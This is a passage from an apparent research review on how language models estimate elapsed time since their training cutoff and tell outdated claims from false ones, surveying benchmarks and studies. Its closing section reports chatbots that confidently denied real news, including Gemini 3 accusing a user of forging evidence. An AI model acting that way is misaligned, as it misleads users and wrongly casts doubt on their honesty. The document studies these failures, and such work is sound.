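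The discussion so far has assumed that the model is given the elapsed time. Often it is not, and then a credible report of a change is also evidence about the date. Dean and Kanazawa inferred the chance of a change from the elapsed time, and Bayes' rule also allows one to infer the elapsed time from a reported change.

Suppose the model thinks it equally likely that 0.25 years or 2 years have passed since its cutoff. It then learns, from a source it has no reason to doubt, that the agency has a new head. At a rate of 0.25 a year, the chance of a change is 6.1% in the shorter period and 39.3% in the longer one. The probability that two years have passed is therefore:

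0.393 / (0.061 + 0.393) = 87%

Other beliefs become more doubtful as a result, even if the document does not mention them. The chance that the head of another agency has also left rises from 23% to 35%. For a fact that changes about once a year, the chance that the model's belief is out of date rises from 54% to 78%. The belief about Rossi's birthplace is no more doubtful than before.

If the model is not sure that the report is true, it should change its estimate of the elapsed time less. With the same allowances for old errors and false documents as before, the contradiction alone raises the probability that two years have passed to about 80%. A contradiction about a birthplace would leave it at 50%, because neither old errors nor, in this example, false documents become more common as time passes. The model can interpret the document without first settling the date. Even if the two periods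 are equally likely at the outset, there is about an 85% chance that a change explains the contradiction.

Further changes add to the evidence if they are independent. Learning that a second agency has a new head would raise the probability that two years have passed from 87% to 98%. But a new government may replace a dozen agency heads in one week, in which case the second appointment adds little evidence.

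The model also has to count the beliefs that are still true. Suppose it checks ten agencies and finds one new head and nine it already knew. If two years had passed, it should have found about four new heads, so the probability of two years falls to 11%, even though the model has learned of a change. Reporters write about people who take over agencies and seldom about people who are still running them, so a model that reads ten stories about new appointments will tend to overestimate how much time has passed. A current directory of all the agencies would also list the heads who have stayed.

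## Does a model know how old its knowledge is?

To judge whether a document reports a change, a model needs estimates of its knowledge cutoff, today's date, and how often facts of that kind change. The calculation for Rossi and Bianchi used given values for all three. Models are often wrong about their cutoffs and tend to respond as if little or no time has passed since. Researchers know less about whether models can tell changeable facts from fixed ones.

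### Stated cutoffs

Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that developers publish a cutoff to warn users about unreliable answers, not to guarantee that the model has seen nothing newer. The date may cover only pretraining, the main stage of training on a large collection of text, while user feedback collected later adds some newer information. Some developers, such as Mistral, do not publish a cutoff.

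One of their examples is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which gives its cutoff as October 2023, as OpenAI does. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, it reported no meeting. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November, although news of the meeting came only on 8 November, after the stated cutoff. They concede that this could be a guess, because reports of a possible November visit had appeared in October.

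The release date is a firmer limit, since training cannot include text written after the developer finished the model. The developer can still add newer facts through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. The system prompt for a version of Claude with a November 2024 cutoff reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025.

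Asking the model for its cutoff is often worse than asking its developer. Pęzik and colleagues scored each answer to their news questions from 0 to 2, then used a statistical method to find the dates after which a model's average score dropped. The table compares those dates with the stated ones. (GPT-4o's own answer comes from Paleka and colleagues.)

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | When scores dropped |
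|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | November 2023 | Late 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |

A model's scores can drop even when it has the relevant knowledge, because developers train many models to decline questions about events after the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 29% of the questions about events before February 2023, 47% of those about the next 22 months, and 95% of those about later events. Some of the early drop in its accuracy may therefore reflect refusals. GPT-OSS-120B, by contrast, declined only 32% of the questions about events after September 2023 and tried to answer the rest.

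### Different cutoffs for different subjects

Even an accurate cutoff may not apply equally to everything a model has learned. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,226 dated facts about the American economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Each question offered three or four answers. For figures, the researchers counted only the months in which repeating the previous month's value would give the wrong answer. Guessing would be right about 27% of the time.

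GPT-5's knowledge of these facts ended in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff of September 2024. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, although Meta gives its cutoff as December 2023. Pęzik and colleagues used news questions and put Llama 3.3's cutoff at about October 2023. Both results could be right if Llama learned more in training about the news of 2022 and 2023 than about the share prices. But Llama answered only 43% of the financial questions correctly overall, so the end of its knowledge is harder to locate than GPT-5's.

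*Dated Data* (2024) calls the date up to which a model reflects a particular source its effective cutoff for that source. For many models, especially newer ones, the effective cutoffs differed drastically from the cutoffs their developers reported. The study traces the difference to two problems with training data. Developers try to remove duplicate documents, but old versions can remain in the data. They also rely on Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, whose releases contain text much older than the release date. Someone asking for tax advice might see that a model's reported cutoff is 2023 and not realize that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022.

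Models' accuracy also varies by country. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on more than 23,000 questions about notable events. For events before 2023, which precede every model's cutoff, accuracy for nine of the 22 countries was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States, and the largest gap was 40 points. Models also tended to do better on richer countries. A model is therefore more likely to have been wrong from the start about an agency in a country that its training text rarely covered.

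Recall may decline before the cutoff, but this is less certain. In the same test, accuracy was fairly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and fell for events from 2023 to 2025, but the later period includes events after the models' cutoffs. Pęzik and colleagues give more precise dates. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, averaged 1.11 points out of 2 on events up to February 2023, 0.88 on events from then until May 2024, and 0.13 on later events. But scores for Claude Sonnet 4, Kimi K2 and two Mistral models also first drop in the second half of February 2023. Four developers are unlikely to have changed their training data at the same point by chance. They may share a source of web text that has less material from after that date, or the test's questions may get harder.

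These gaps matter because a model should count elapsed time from when its information about the subject ended. Suppose its information about agencies ended two and a half years before the stated cutoff, as Llama's financial knowledge apparently did. Half a year after the stated cutoff, that information is three years old. At the change rate of 0.25 a year used for Rossi, the chance that a given agency head has left is then 53%, whereas counting from the stated cutoff would give 12%.

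### Knowing what it knows

A model might not need an accurate cutoff if it could recognize which facts it has learned. Qian and colleagues tested this by offering each possible value twice, once with a claim to know it and once with a statement that it was a guess. GPT-5 chose an option that claimed knowledge for 38% of the facts, but it chose the right value for 76% of those that counted towards its score. When it chose "I do not know", the value it picked was still right 61% of the time.

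Two small Qwen models erred in the other direction, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but getting only 36–37% right. Llama 3.3 70B kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after its accuracy had fallen to chance. The claims have some value, since all four of the larger models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know than on others from the same period. But "I do not know" from GPT-5 is poor evidence that a fact dates from after its cutoff.

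The multiple-choice format may exaggerate how much GPT-5 knows. Picking Intel's closing price from four options is easier than producing it, and a model can sometimes extrapolate a trend without having learned the figure. But extrapolation cannot explain everything, because on facts GPT-5 said it did not know, its accuracy was 75% within the period it knew about and 33% afterwards.

### What year does a model assume it is?

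If nothing in its context gives the date, a model has to assume one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) used two kinds of prompt to find out which year models assume. One asked for the current year directly. The other gave the model an opening such as "In 1960 there" and measured whether the past tense ("was") or the present and future ("is" and "will") was more likely to come next. By varying the year, the researchers could find the year at which the past tense stopped being more likely, which is the year the model treats as the present when choosing a tense.

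The verb-tense test covered 13 base models, which have not yet had the further training that turns them into chat assistants. The implied present was within 0.85 years of the training cutoff on average. Base models answered the direct question inconsistently, but after further training, two versions of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, answered 2023 every time, which was the year their training data ended.

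A model that isn't given the date therefore behaves roughly as if its training had just ended. The calculation for Rossi showed that a model that assumes this will tend to reject true news of her successor.

The obvious remedy is to put the date in the system prompt. The researchers tried this with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 and checked whether each model then stated that year and changed its verb tenses to match.

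| Model | Stated the year in the prompt | Tenses matched that year |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, trained with a year in its system prompt | 94% | 2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100% | 1% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100% | 53% |

Most of these models can repeat a date from the prompt, but their tenses usually still imply a different year. The tenses seem to come from pretraining, in which a model is trained on many sentences that pair years with verbs, while the stated year seems to come mainly from later training. When the researchers added 200 to the years in OLMo's later training data, the model gave the current year as 2223, while its tenses still implied 2022.

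The table makes the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because hardly anyone needs a model to behave as if it were 1900 or 2250. The small OLMo model in the first row got both the stated year and the tenses right when prompted with 2029, although its tenses implied 2024 when it was prompted with 2041. A model that uses the wrong tense may still judge a document correctly, but nobody tested that here. However, some models do reject the real date when a user supplies it, with consequences discussed below.

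### How a date changes the answer

A date in the prompt can change how a model describes its answer without changing the answer. Qian and colleagues told models to assume that it was the last day of an earlier month, then asked them to predict a figure for the following month. GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome far less often, down from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. With the date set to 31 December 2020, it gave $55.51 as Intel's closing share price for January 2021, which was exactly right. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B behaved similarly. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often than before, but its accuracy also changed little.

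These questions named the month they were about, so the correct answer was the same whatever the date. But the correct answer to "Who heads the agency?" depends on when someone asks, so a date can indicate which of several names the model should give, as well as change the wording.

### Which facts can change?

Even a model with the right date needs to distinguish facts that may have changed, such as who heads an agency, from facts that cannot, such as a person's birthplace. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* cites several earlier studies as evidence that a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, carry information about time or about which facts can change. These studies include two tests from 2024, *MuLan* by Fierro and colleagues and *DynamicQA* by Marjanović and colleagues, and a 2026 study by Dey and colleagues that combines the two tests.

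A model may have this information without using it well, since the study of context and stored knowledge described earlier found that models were more likely to accept altered documents about fixed facts than about facts that can change.

The calculation also needs the rate at which a fact changes, not just the knowledge that it can change, and that rate can depend on how precise the question is. In Qian and colleagues' data, the previous month's figure was still the closest of the four options for 47% of the numerical facts. Most of those figures had probably changed a little, but not enough to change the best answer.

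### When a model has learned both answers

Training text covers many years, so a model can learn from older pages that Rossi heads an agency and from newer ones that Bianchi does. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* calls it a parametric temporal conflict when the model can produce the newer name but prefers the older one if the question has no date.

To find such conflicts, the researchers took 8,746 changes of head of state, head of government, chief executive, chairperson and head coach between 2010 and 2024 from Wikidata. They required the outgoing person to have served at least 180 days and the successor to have started within 60 days after they left. These checks were automatic, and nobody has yet finished checking even a sample by hand.

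They asked each model about every change twice, first with a plain question such as "Who is the head coach of this club?" and then with one that began "As of" and a date in the successor's term. They compared the probabilities the model assigned to the predecessor's and successor's names, adjusted for length, rather than having it write an answer. They counted a conflict when the predecessor's name scored higher with the plain question and the successor's name scored higher with the dated one.

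A model that has never learned the successor's name might still rank it higher by accident. The researchers therefore kept a change for a given model only if the newer name, in reply to the dated question, had an average probability of about 5% or more per token. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Model | Changes that passed the filter | Conflicts among these | Conflicts resolved by a date |
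|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28% | 4.1% | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 65% | 8.5% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 10.3% | 81% |

The last column shows how often a second dated wording, which puts "In" and a year before the plain question, also made the newer name score higher. It covers only conflicts, which are by definition cases where the "As of" question had already done so. The 61–81% is therefore not the share of outdated answers that a date corrects.

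A date made much less difference across all 8,746 changes. Llama ranked the newer name higher for 46% of them with the plain question and about 51% with the dated one. When Llama preferred the older name, the dated question reversed that preference only about one time in seven. For the smallest Qwen model, it did so about one time in twenty. In most of the cases where the date did not reverse the preference, the model may not have learned of the change. Parametric temporal conflict therefore causes some outdated answers in these models, but it is probably not the main cause.

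The effect also largely disappeared when the models wrote their own answers. With a date in front of the question, they gave the newer name in only 1–15% of the conflict cases tested. Often they named nobody, as in "The head of state of Sri Lanka is the President." Base models often fail this way, and chat models might give the newer name much more often. The researchers left out chat models because their extra training makes it harder to see what pretraining alone has stored.

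### Where the preference arises

Activation patching helps show where in the model the date takes effect. The researchers ran a model on the dated question and saved its hidden state at one layer. They then ran it on the plain question, which had no date, and replaced its hidden state at the same layer with the saved one. At the most effective layer, this made the newer name win in 72–85% of conflicts.

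Patching had almost no effect in roughly the first 60% of layers. This fits the evidence from *PRISM Edit* that a date influences a model's answer only in its later layers. The older and newer names may both be available to the model until quite late in its processing.

In another experiment, the researchers calculated the average shift that a date produces in the hidden state and added it while the model read the plain question. This reversed 29–62% of conflicts, while a random shift of the same size reversed 18–31%. The direction of the shift therefore matters, but a fair number of the preferences for the older name were weak enough for a random shift to reverse.

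A user cannot tell from any of this which answers to distrust. The researchers trained a simple detector to recognize conflicts from a model's hidden state, then tested it on questions about places and organizations that were not among its training examples. It scored between 0.47 and 0.66 at ranking conflicts above other questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the main setting, it caught only 3–23% of the conflicts.

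For Mistral, the detector raised the most false alarms per question on heads of state and chief executives, the posts where conflicts were also most common. It may have learned which kinds of fact tend to produce conflicts without being able to identify the individual cases, just as someone who knows how often agency heads change can't tell from that which ones have left.

The four models are small (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) and differ in training data and cutoffs as well as size. Conflicts were more common in the larger ones, but that is too little evidence to predict what happens in today's most capable models. The study also covers only jobs or offices that one person holds at a time, so its results may not apply to laws, prices or medical guidelines.

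### Contradicting an answer but not the knowledge behind it

If a model has learned both names, a document can contradict its stored belief and still agree with other information it has stored. Suppose Bianchi replaced Rossi three months before the training cutoff. The model was trained on years of text about Rossi and only a few reports about Bianchi, so it answers "Rossi". A document that names Bianchi contradicts that answer but matches those reports.

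The case also complicates the earlier calculation, which counted only changes after the cutoff and treated beliefs that were already wrong at the cutoff as old errors. Here the belief was wrong at the cutoff because the world had changed. A model that classified it as an old error would revise when it should update, and would remove Rossi from its account of the agency's history.

A model can check the document with little extra compute by first answering the question for two dates, one well before its cutoff and one close to it. If it names Rossi for the earlier date and Bianchi for the later one, that is evidence of a handover and gives the document some independent support. The model needs to answer before reading the document because it may otherwise copy the name from it. If the model names Rossi for both dates, there may still have been a handover. Bianchi may have taken over after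 the cutoff, or the model may have learned too little about the appointment for the date in the question to change its answer.

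## Can models tell an outdated claim from a false one?

A model's memory does not include changes that came after its training cutoff, so the model has to rely on the document for them. Documents often contain clues about why they contradict a stored belief, and large models respond to the clearest ones. But most tests of this skill ask models to sort out disagreements among several documents. Researchers know much less about how well models can identify why a document contradicts their own memory.

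### Clues in the document

A document's date limits which changes it could be reporting. If a model's cutoff is January 2026 and a page from June 2026 names Bianchi instead of Rossi, Bianchi may have replaced Rossi after the cutoff. A page from 2023 can't be reporting a change that recent. It may predate Rossi's appointment, or the model may have been wrong about her. A recent date doesn't prove that anything changed, because people also publish corrections after the cutoff and websites sometimes put new dates on old articles. The model may also be mistaken about its own cutoff, as many are.

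Wording can also help a reader tell an outdated claim from a false one. "Succeeded", "since May" and "no longer" suggest that the world has changed, while "erratum" and "contrary to earlier reports" suggest a mistake. The reader still has to work out which claim the words apply to. "Correction: Bianchi succeeded Rossi in March, not April" corrects an earlier article, but a model that believes Rossi is still head learns of a handover from it. "Bianchi has run the agency since May 2023" suggests a change, but if the sentence is true, a model's belief that Rossi was head in March 2025 was false from the start.

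The most useful clue is wording in the document that indicates the old answer used to be true. If a model learned that Rossi is head, the phrase "Bianchi, who succeeded Rossi" is consistent with what the model learned about the past and contradicts it only about the present. An accurate document would not include that phrase if Rossi had never been head.

In the calculation for Rossi and Bianchi, the chance of a change was 90%, the chance of an old error was 4%, and the chance of a false document was 6%. Suppose that 40% of accurate reports of a handover describe Rossi as the previous head, and that 20% of false documents do. If the document describes her that way, the chance of a change rises to 97% and the chance that the document is false falls to 3%. If it doesn't, the chance of a change falls only to 86%, because many accurate reports leave out the predecessor.

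Even this clue can mislead, because the document's author may have taken Rossi's name from the same faulty directory the model learned from. A hoaxer can also invent a succession, and the experiment with the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome suggests that models are much more likely to accept a false claim when it comes with a history. A birthplace can't change, so any wording that implies it did is a reason to doubt the document.

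### How much does a date help?

Dates alone have little effect on models. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collects 317 reversals of official guidance or rules in medicine, law, software and online platform policy. One example is the Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the doctrine that American courts should defer to federal agencies.

For 50 of these reversals, official sources showed when the old rule stopped applying. The researchers gave each model the same old document twice, once with a date on which the rule was still in force and once with a later date. The right answer was the old rule the first time and the new one the second. Changing the date alone had a modest effect on the models' answers. If the prompt also stated when the old rule stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 cases when the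 statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved less.

The comparison slightly favors the explicit statement over dates, because the statement settles whether a guideline has been replaced, while knowing only that the guideline is ten years old does not. Still, the result suggests that a large model could make good use of a sentence like "Rossi served until March 2026".

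In another part of the study, models first answered from memory and then read an outdated document. Without any instruction to trust the document, 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's became wrong. Matching up-to-date documents persuaded the models 97–100% of the time. Good stored knowledge gave little protection. A single outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right. Ranking results partly by date before the model read them reduced such errors by only 4.6–10 percentage points, and only helped if the dates were accurate.

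These experiments gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned. But every document was either current or had once been correct, so the results cannot show whether models treat outdated and false documents differently.

### Sorting disagreements among documents

Other researchers have tested whether models can name the reason documents disagree with each other, rather than with what the model learned. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) assembled 458 questions and an average of about nine Google results for each. Two annotators sorted each set of results into one of five categories and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the outcome. The researchers also specified how a model should respond in each category, based on what a person would typically do.

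| Category | Questions | Expected behavior |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without raising doubts or alternatives |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the compatible answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Summarize the different views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Give the most recent answer; mentioning older sources is optional |
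| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the inaccurate source and answer from reliable ones |

The annotators found only five cases of misinformation, probably because search engines rank unreliable pages low. In one, a page gave 30 May 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of the television series *Prison Break*, but the season began on 4 April and ended on 30 May.

Cattan and colleagues gave five models the definitions and examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, naming the right category 65.3% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 72B did worst, at 53.1%. Always choosing "no conflict" would have been right 35% of the time.

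The models were much better at finding the answer than at presenting it properly. With an ordinary prompt, their responses followed the expected behavior only 59–68% of the time, although they contained the correct answer 87–92% of the time when a question had just one. Asked how many people had visited the International Space Station, one model gave 258 as of May 2022, then added that other sources put the number above 260. It presented an old figure and a newer one as conflicting claims, although a more recent source in the results gave 279.

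Telling the models the correct category raised the share of responses with the expected behavior by an average of 24 percentage points. The gain was much smaller on questions involving outdated information or misinformation, which the researchers pooled because both require choosing one answer. On these questions, the thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash improved only from 74.2% to 80.3%, and some of its remaining errors came from hedging between old and new answers.

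Pooling outdated and false claims makes sense if the aim is to give the right answer about the present, but an outdated claim can still be right about the past. The visitor count of 258 was presumably right in May 2022 and still belongs in an account of that year, while the wrong date for *Prison Break* was never right. Because mentioning older sources is optional, a model could meet the expected behavior for both categories by giving one answer and discarding the rest.

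### Can a simpler classifier do the job?

A system can name the category without writing prose. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, gave the same task to 11 "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without generating text. They tested the models on 406 of the 458 questions and used the other 52 to choose settings.

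The table shows several of these systems alongside two Gemini models. The F1 score combines the share of real cases a system found with the share of its labels that were correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| System | Correct category | F1, outdated | F1, misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 70.0% | 66.1 | 25.0 |
| Liquid d1 Ultra | 67.0% | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 66.7% | 67.2 | 11.8 |
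| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 66.3% | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.3% | 59.0 | 9.8 |
| ScaleDown Classify-1 | 50.0% | 27.5 | 0.0 |

Ten of the 11 decision models matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the paid ones cost 4 to 39 times less. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash was significantly more accurate than eight of them. Differences under about five points could easily be chance, and the misinformation scores mean very little because the test contained only four cases.

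To get more cases, the researchers took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and rewrote one source for each question to give a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 52% of the altered sets as misinformation, but only 3% of the originals. It labeled another 20% of the altered sets as some other kind of disagreement and missed the disagreement in the remaining 28%. The decision models labeled between 7% and 67% of the altered sets as misinformation, but the model that reached 67% also gave that label to 18% of the originals.

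The decision models' probabilities often reflected alterations that their labels did not. In 66–86% of comparisons between an altered set and an original, the models assigned a higher probability of misinformation to the altered set. A developer could therefore catch more false sources by lowering the probability at which a source is flagged, but this would also produce more false alarms. However, a false statement is easy to define when it appears among pages that otherwise agree. A model reading a single unfamiliar page about Bianchi would have no such majority to compare it with.

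Khatri and colleagues also tested how much the classifiers relied on dates, by removing the dates in one test and adding a ranking of the sources by age in another. Neither change significantly affected the accuracy of any decision model. Gemini 3.8 Flash identified 67% of the outdated cases without dates, compared with 69% with them. The researchers suggest that the models instead recognize outdated sources by phrases such as "former" and "as of", and by the conflicting values themselves. This is plausible and fits the weak effect of dates that Ahmed and colleagues found, but confirming it would require removing those phrases as well.

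Splitting the task into simpler questions did not help. One version asked separately whether the sources differed, whether their answers were compatible, whether the subject was a matter of opinion, whether the answer had changed and whether a source was wrong. It was less accurate than the single question for all 11 models. One model put the probability that some source was wrong above 50% on average in every category, including "no conflict". The researchers then treated a factual disagreement as misinformation to the extent that a change over time did not explain it, but this was not significantly better than the single question for any model.

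It is also unclear whether a predicted category leads to better answers. When Gemini 2.5 Flash both wrote and judged the answers, using its own predicted categories raised the share of answers with the expected behavior from 87.9% to 91.6%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the share fell from 91.1% to 89.7%, which could be due to chance. Supplying the correct categories improved the results with either judge.

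### When is a claim outdated rather than false?

A benchmark needs a rule for separating outdated claims from false ones. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) classifies a conflict as temporal if every claim was true at its own time, and as misinformation if some claims are factually wrong.

The rule separates changes from errors, but it doesn't identify whether the existing belief or the new story is wrong. It counts the conflict as misinformation if Rossi never headed the agency or if the story about Bianchi is a hoax. The reader must reject the belief about Rossi in the first case and the story in the second.

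The ContextConflict dataset contains 5,781 examples of six types of conflict, including 960 temporal conflicts and 1,004 misinformation conflicts. For these two types, the researchers scored whether a model answered a question correctly after reading the conflicting passages, but did not ask it to name the type of conflict. The table shows results for six of the seven models.

| Model | Temporal | Misinformation |
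|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7% | 38.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64.5% | 51.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.9% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.7% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.5% | 27.5% |

All but the smallest model did better on temporal conflicts. These may be easier partly because the researchers added explicit dates to most of the passages and generated questions about specific years. A model can match the year in the question to a passage without considering why the passages disagree. Many of the misinformation examples pair real scientific findings with invented ones written in the same style, so there is no date to match.

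The models tended to favor whichever passage came first, so some errors had little to do with the type of conflict. When the researchers adjusted the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to counteract this preference, its accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%.

The temporal examples also don't fit their own definition. Most come from an earlier benchmark, *ConflictBank* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), because the only other source, Cattan and colleagues' dataset, has just 62 cases of outdated information. *ConflictBank* creates a misinformation conflict by replacing part of a true statement with something false. It creates a temporal conflict the same way but adds a future date, as in "Elon Musk is the CEO of Google in 2035", so that the claim won't clash with recent facts a model has learned.

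ConflictBank was an early attempt to separate conflicts by cause, with more than seven million claims and supporting passages, but its temporal category contains no facts that actually changed. For example, a claim about who will run Tesla in the future does not contradict the fact that Musk runs it today. Nobody knows whether such a claim will ever be true, so it cannot stand in for one that used to be true.

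Su and colleagues tested 12 models on questions the models could answer correctly from memory. When given only a contradictory passage, every model kept its original answer less than half the time, and all gave it up more often for claims about the future than for undated false ones. The researchers concluded that temporal conflicts cause more confusion. But the results are hard to interpret, because if a passage reported a real change, giving up the old answer about the present would be correct.

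### Outdated information as a kind of misinformation

In *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat outdated information as one of three types of misinformation, so they don't separate outdated claims from false ones. Their benchmark, MisBench, contains more than 10 million passages. Its temporal passages are supposed to represent outdated knowledge, but like those in ConflictBank, they combine a false statement with a future date.

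The models read one passage at a time and answered whether it was misinformation. GPT-4o correctly labeled 91.4% of the ordinary false passages and 99.3% of the temporal ones when it knew the underlying fact. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 19.2% and 36.3%. GPT-4o still labeled 98.9% of the temporal passages correctly when it did not know the fact, so it hardly needed its memory to identify them. It probably recognized them by their future date.

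A model could get a perfect score on the temporal passages by rejecting everything dated after its training cutoff. In practice, it would also reject every true report of a recent change, including the news about Bianchi. The benchmark cannot detect this failure because none of its temporal passages reports a real change.

Giving outdated and false claims the same label also hides a difference in how far to trust their sources. An outdated staff directory is still good evidence about the year it describes, while a hoax is not. Training a system to call both misinformation would give it no basis for keeping the directory as a historical record.

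### Do the results carry over to a clash with memory?

Cattan et al. and Yang et al. deliberately limited their studies to disagreements among documents. In that task, the model's input contains all the competing claims, often with dates, publishers and surrounding text. A stored belief comes with none of these details, so the model usually cannot identify where it learned Rossi's name, how many sources agreed or how recent they were.

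Models should still be able to use clues like "who succeeded Rossi" when a document contradicts their own beliefs, because the clues are in the document. Preferring the most recent source is harder, since the outdated claim may be the model's own belief. The model then has to know how old that belief is, and models often misjudge this.

Peng and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the second task is harder. Models that knew a fact kept their correct answer less than 20% of the time after reading a single false passage. They did notably better when they also had a correct passage to compare it with. The researchers therefore had models look up the subject on Wikipedia, write a second passage based on what they found, and compare it with the one they were given. For Llama 3 8B, this raised detection of ordinary false passages from 18% to 71%. The method lets a model compare two documents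 instead of relying on its memory, but it requires a reliable outside source. An outdated passage would also fail the comparison, so the method cannot distinguish outdated claims from claims that were never true.

*Time Present and Time Past* (2026), a test of questions about documents that exist in several dated versions, found that models that answer well with retrieved documents do not necessarily answer well from memory. A Claude model scored only 26% from memory, near the bottom of the ranking, but led all the models with 58% when it could retrieve documents. Part of the gap arose because Claude often declined to answer from memory instead of guessing. Even so, a model's rank with retrieval is a poor guide to how well it can assess its own stored beliefs.

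Research on conflicts between a document and a model's memory often specifies in advance which one the model should trust. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) considers one situation in which the document may be irrelevant or misleading, so the model should rely on its memory, and another in which the document is accurate and the model's knowledge may be "outdated or incorrect", so it should rely on the document. The researchers know which situation applies and adjust the model accordingly. A deployed model would have to work that out, and identifying the second situation would still not establish whether its belief was always wrong or had become outdated.

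Scores for sorting documents therefore probably overstate how well a model would diagnose a contradiction with its own memory. They show that models can often notice an outdated source when they have another to compare it with, but not that a model can tell whether its own belief was once true.

### Tests of the update postulates

Nobody appears to have tested language models against Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. Recent work on the postulates, such as Aravanis and Koutras's, is in formal logic. The benchmarks for sorting conflicts can't replace such a test, because they mostly score one answer about one point in time, and revision and update often give the same answer.

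The example of the two factories, exactly one of which is running, would make a better test. A model should answer that B is idle if it is told that an inspector has seen A running, but not if it is told that the owner has ordered the staff to run A. To test postulate U8, researchers could give the model the owner's order in two separate prompts, one stating that only A was running and the other that only B was. They could then check whether the combined answers match the one it gives when told only that exactly one factory was running.

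## What happens when a model misjudges a report of change?

A model can misjudge a report of change by rejecting true news or by accepting an invented event as real. In the calculation for Rossi and Bianchi, a model that assumed no time had passed since its cutoff rejected true news of a succession as probably false. Users and journalists have published several cases in which chatbots made much the same mistake.

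### True news that models rejected

In each case below, the world had changed since the model's training, but the model treated the report as false or fictional.

| Case | How the model explained the report | Did it search? | What changed its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 on the current year, November 2025 | The user had forged the evidence | No, search was off | The user turned search on |
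| ChatGPT on Maduro's capture, 3 January 2026 | Rumor, or confusion with other events | Apparently not | It searched when asked again two days later |
| Perplexity on Maduro's capture, 3 January 2026 | Misinformation or a hypothetical scenario | Unclear | Unclear, but it was right by 5 January |
| ChatGPT on Machado's Nobel Prize, 6 January 2026 | A newspaper's mistake | No sign of it | Not a quotation from the newspaper |
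| Gemini 3 Pro on news from 2026, February 2026 | Satire, fiction or a test | Yes | Its answers were mostly right despite its doubts |

AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before its release. According to BusinessGhana, which draws on his posts, the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and it insisted that the year was still 2024. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and search results. It replied that he had made them with AI and listed supposed giveaways in the images. He then noticed that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. When he turned it on, the model found the same headlines and accepted the date.

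The model's wrong assumption about the year explains much of this. If it had really been 2024, no genuine article could have carried a date in November 2025, so forgery would have been the obvious conclusion. The model could instead have inferred from the articles that more time had passed than it assumed. But they all came from Karpathy, who could have forged several as easily as one, so they were not independent evidence. He did not choose the pages that the search tool found, which may be why they persuaded the model when the results he had shown it did not.

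On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Within hours, the magazine *Wired* asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen," according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* article *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, quotes more of the reply, which blamed sensational headlines, misinformation on social media, and people mistaking sanctions, criminal charges or rhetoric for military action. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make the same mistake.

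When *Wired* asked about Maduro's capture in January, Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, replied that credible reporting did not support the premise and that he was still president "as of late 2025". He was president then, but the answer wrongly used that fact as evidence about January, when it was compatible with his capture. CJR worries that confident denials like this could persuade users that somebody has been manipulating them.

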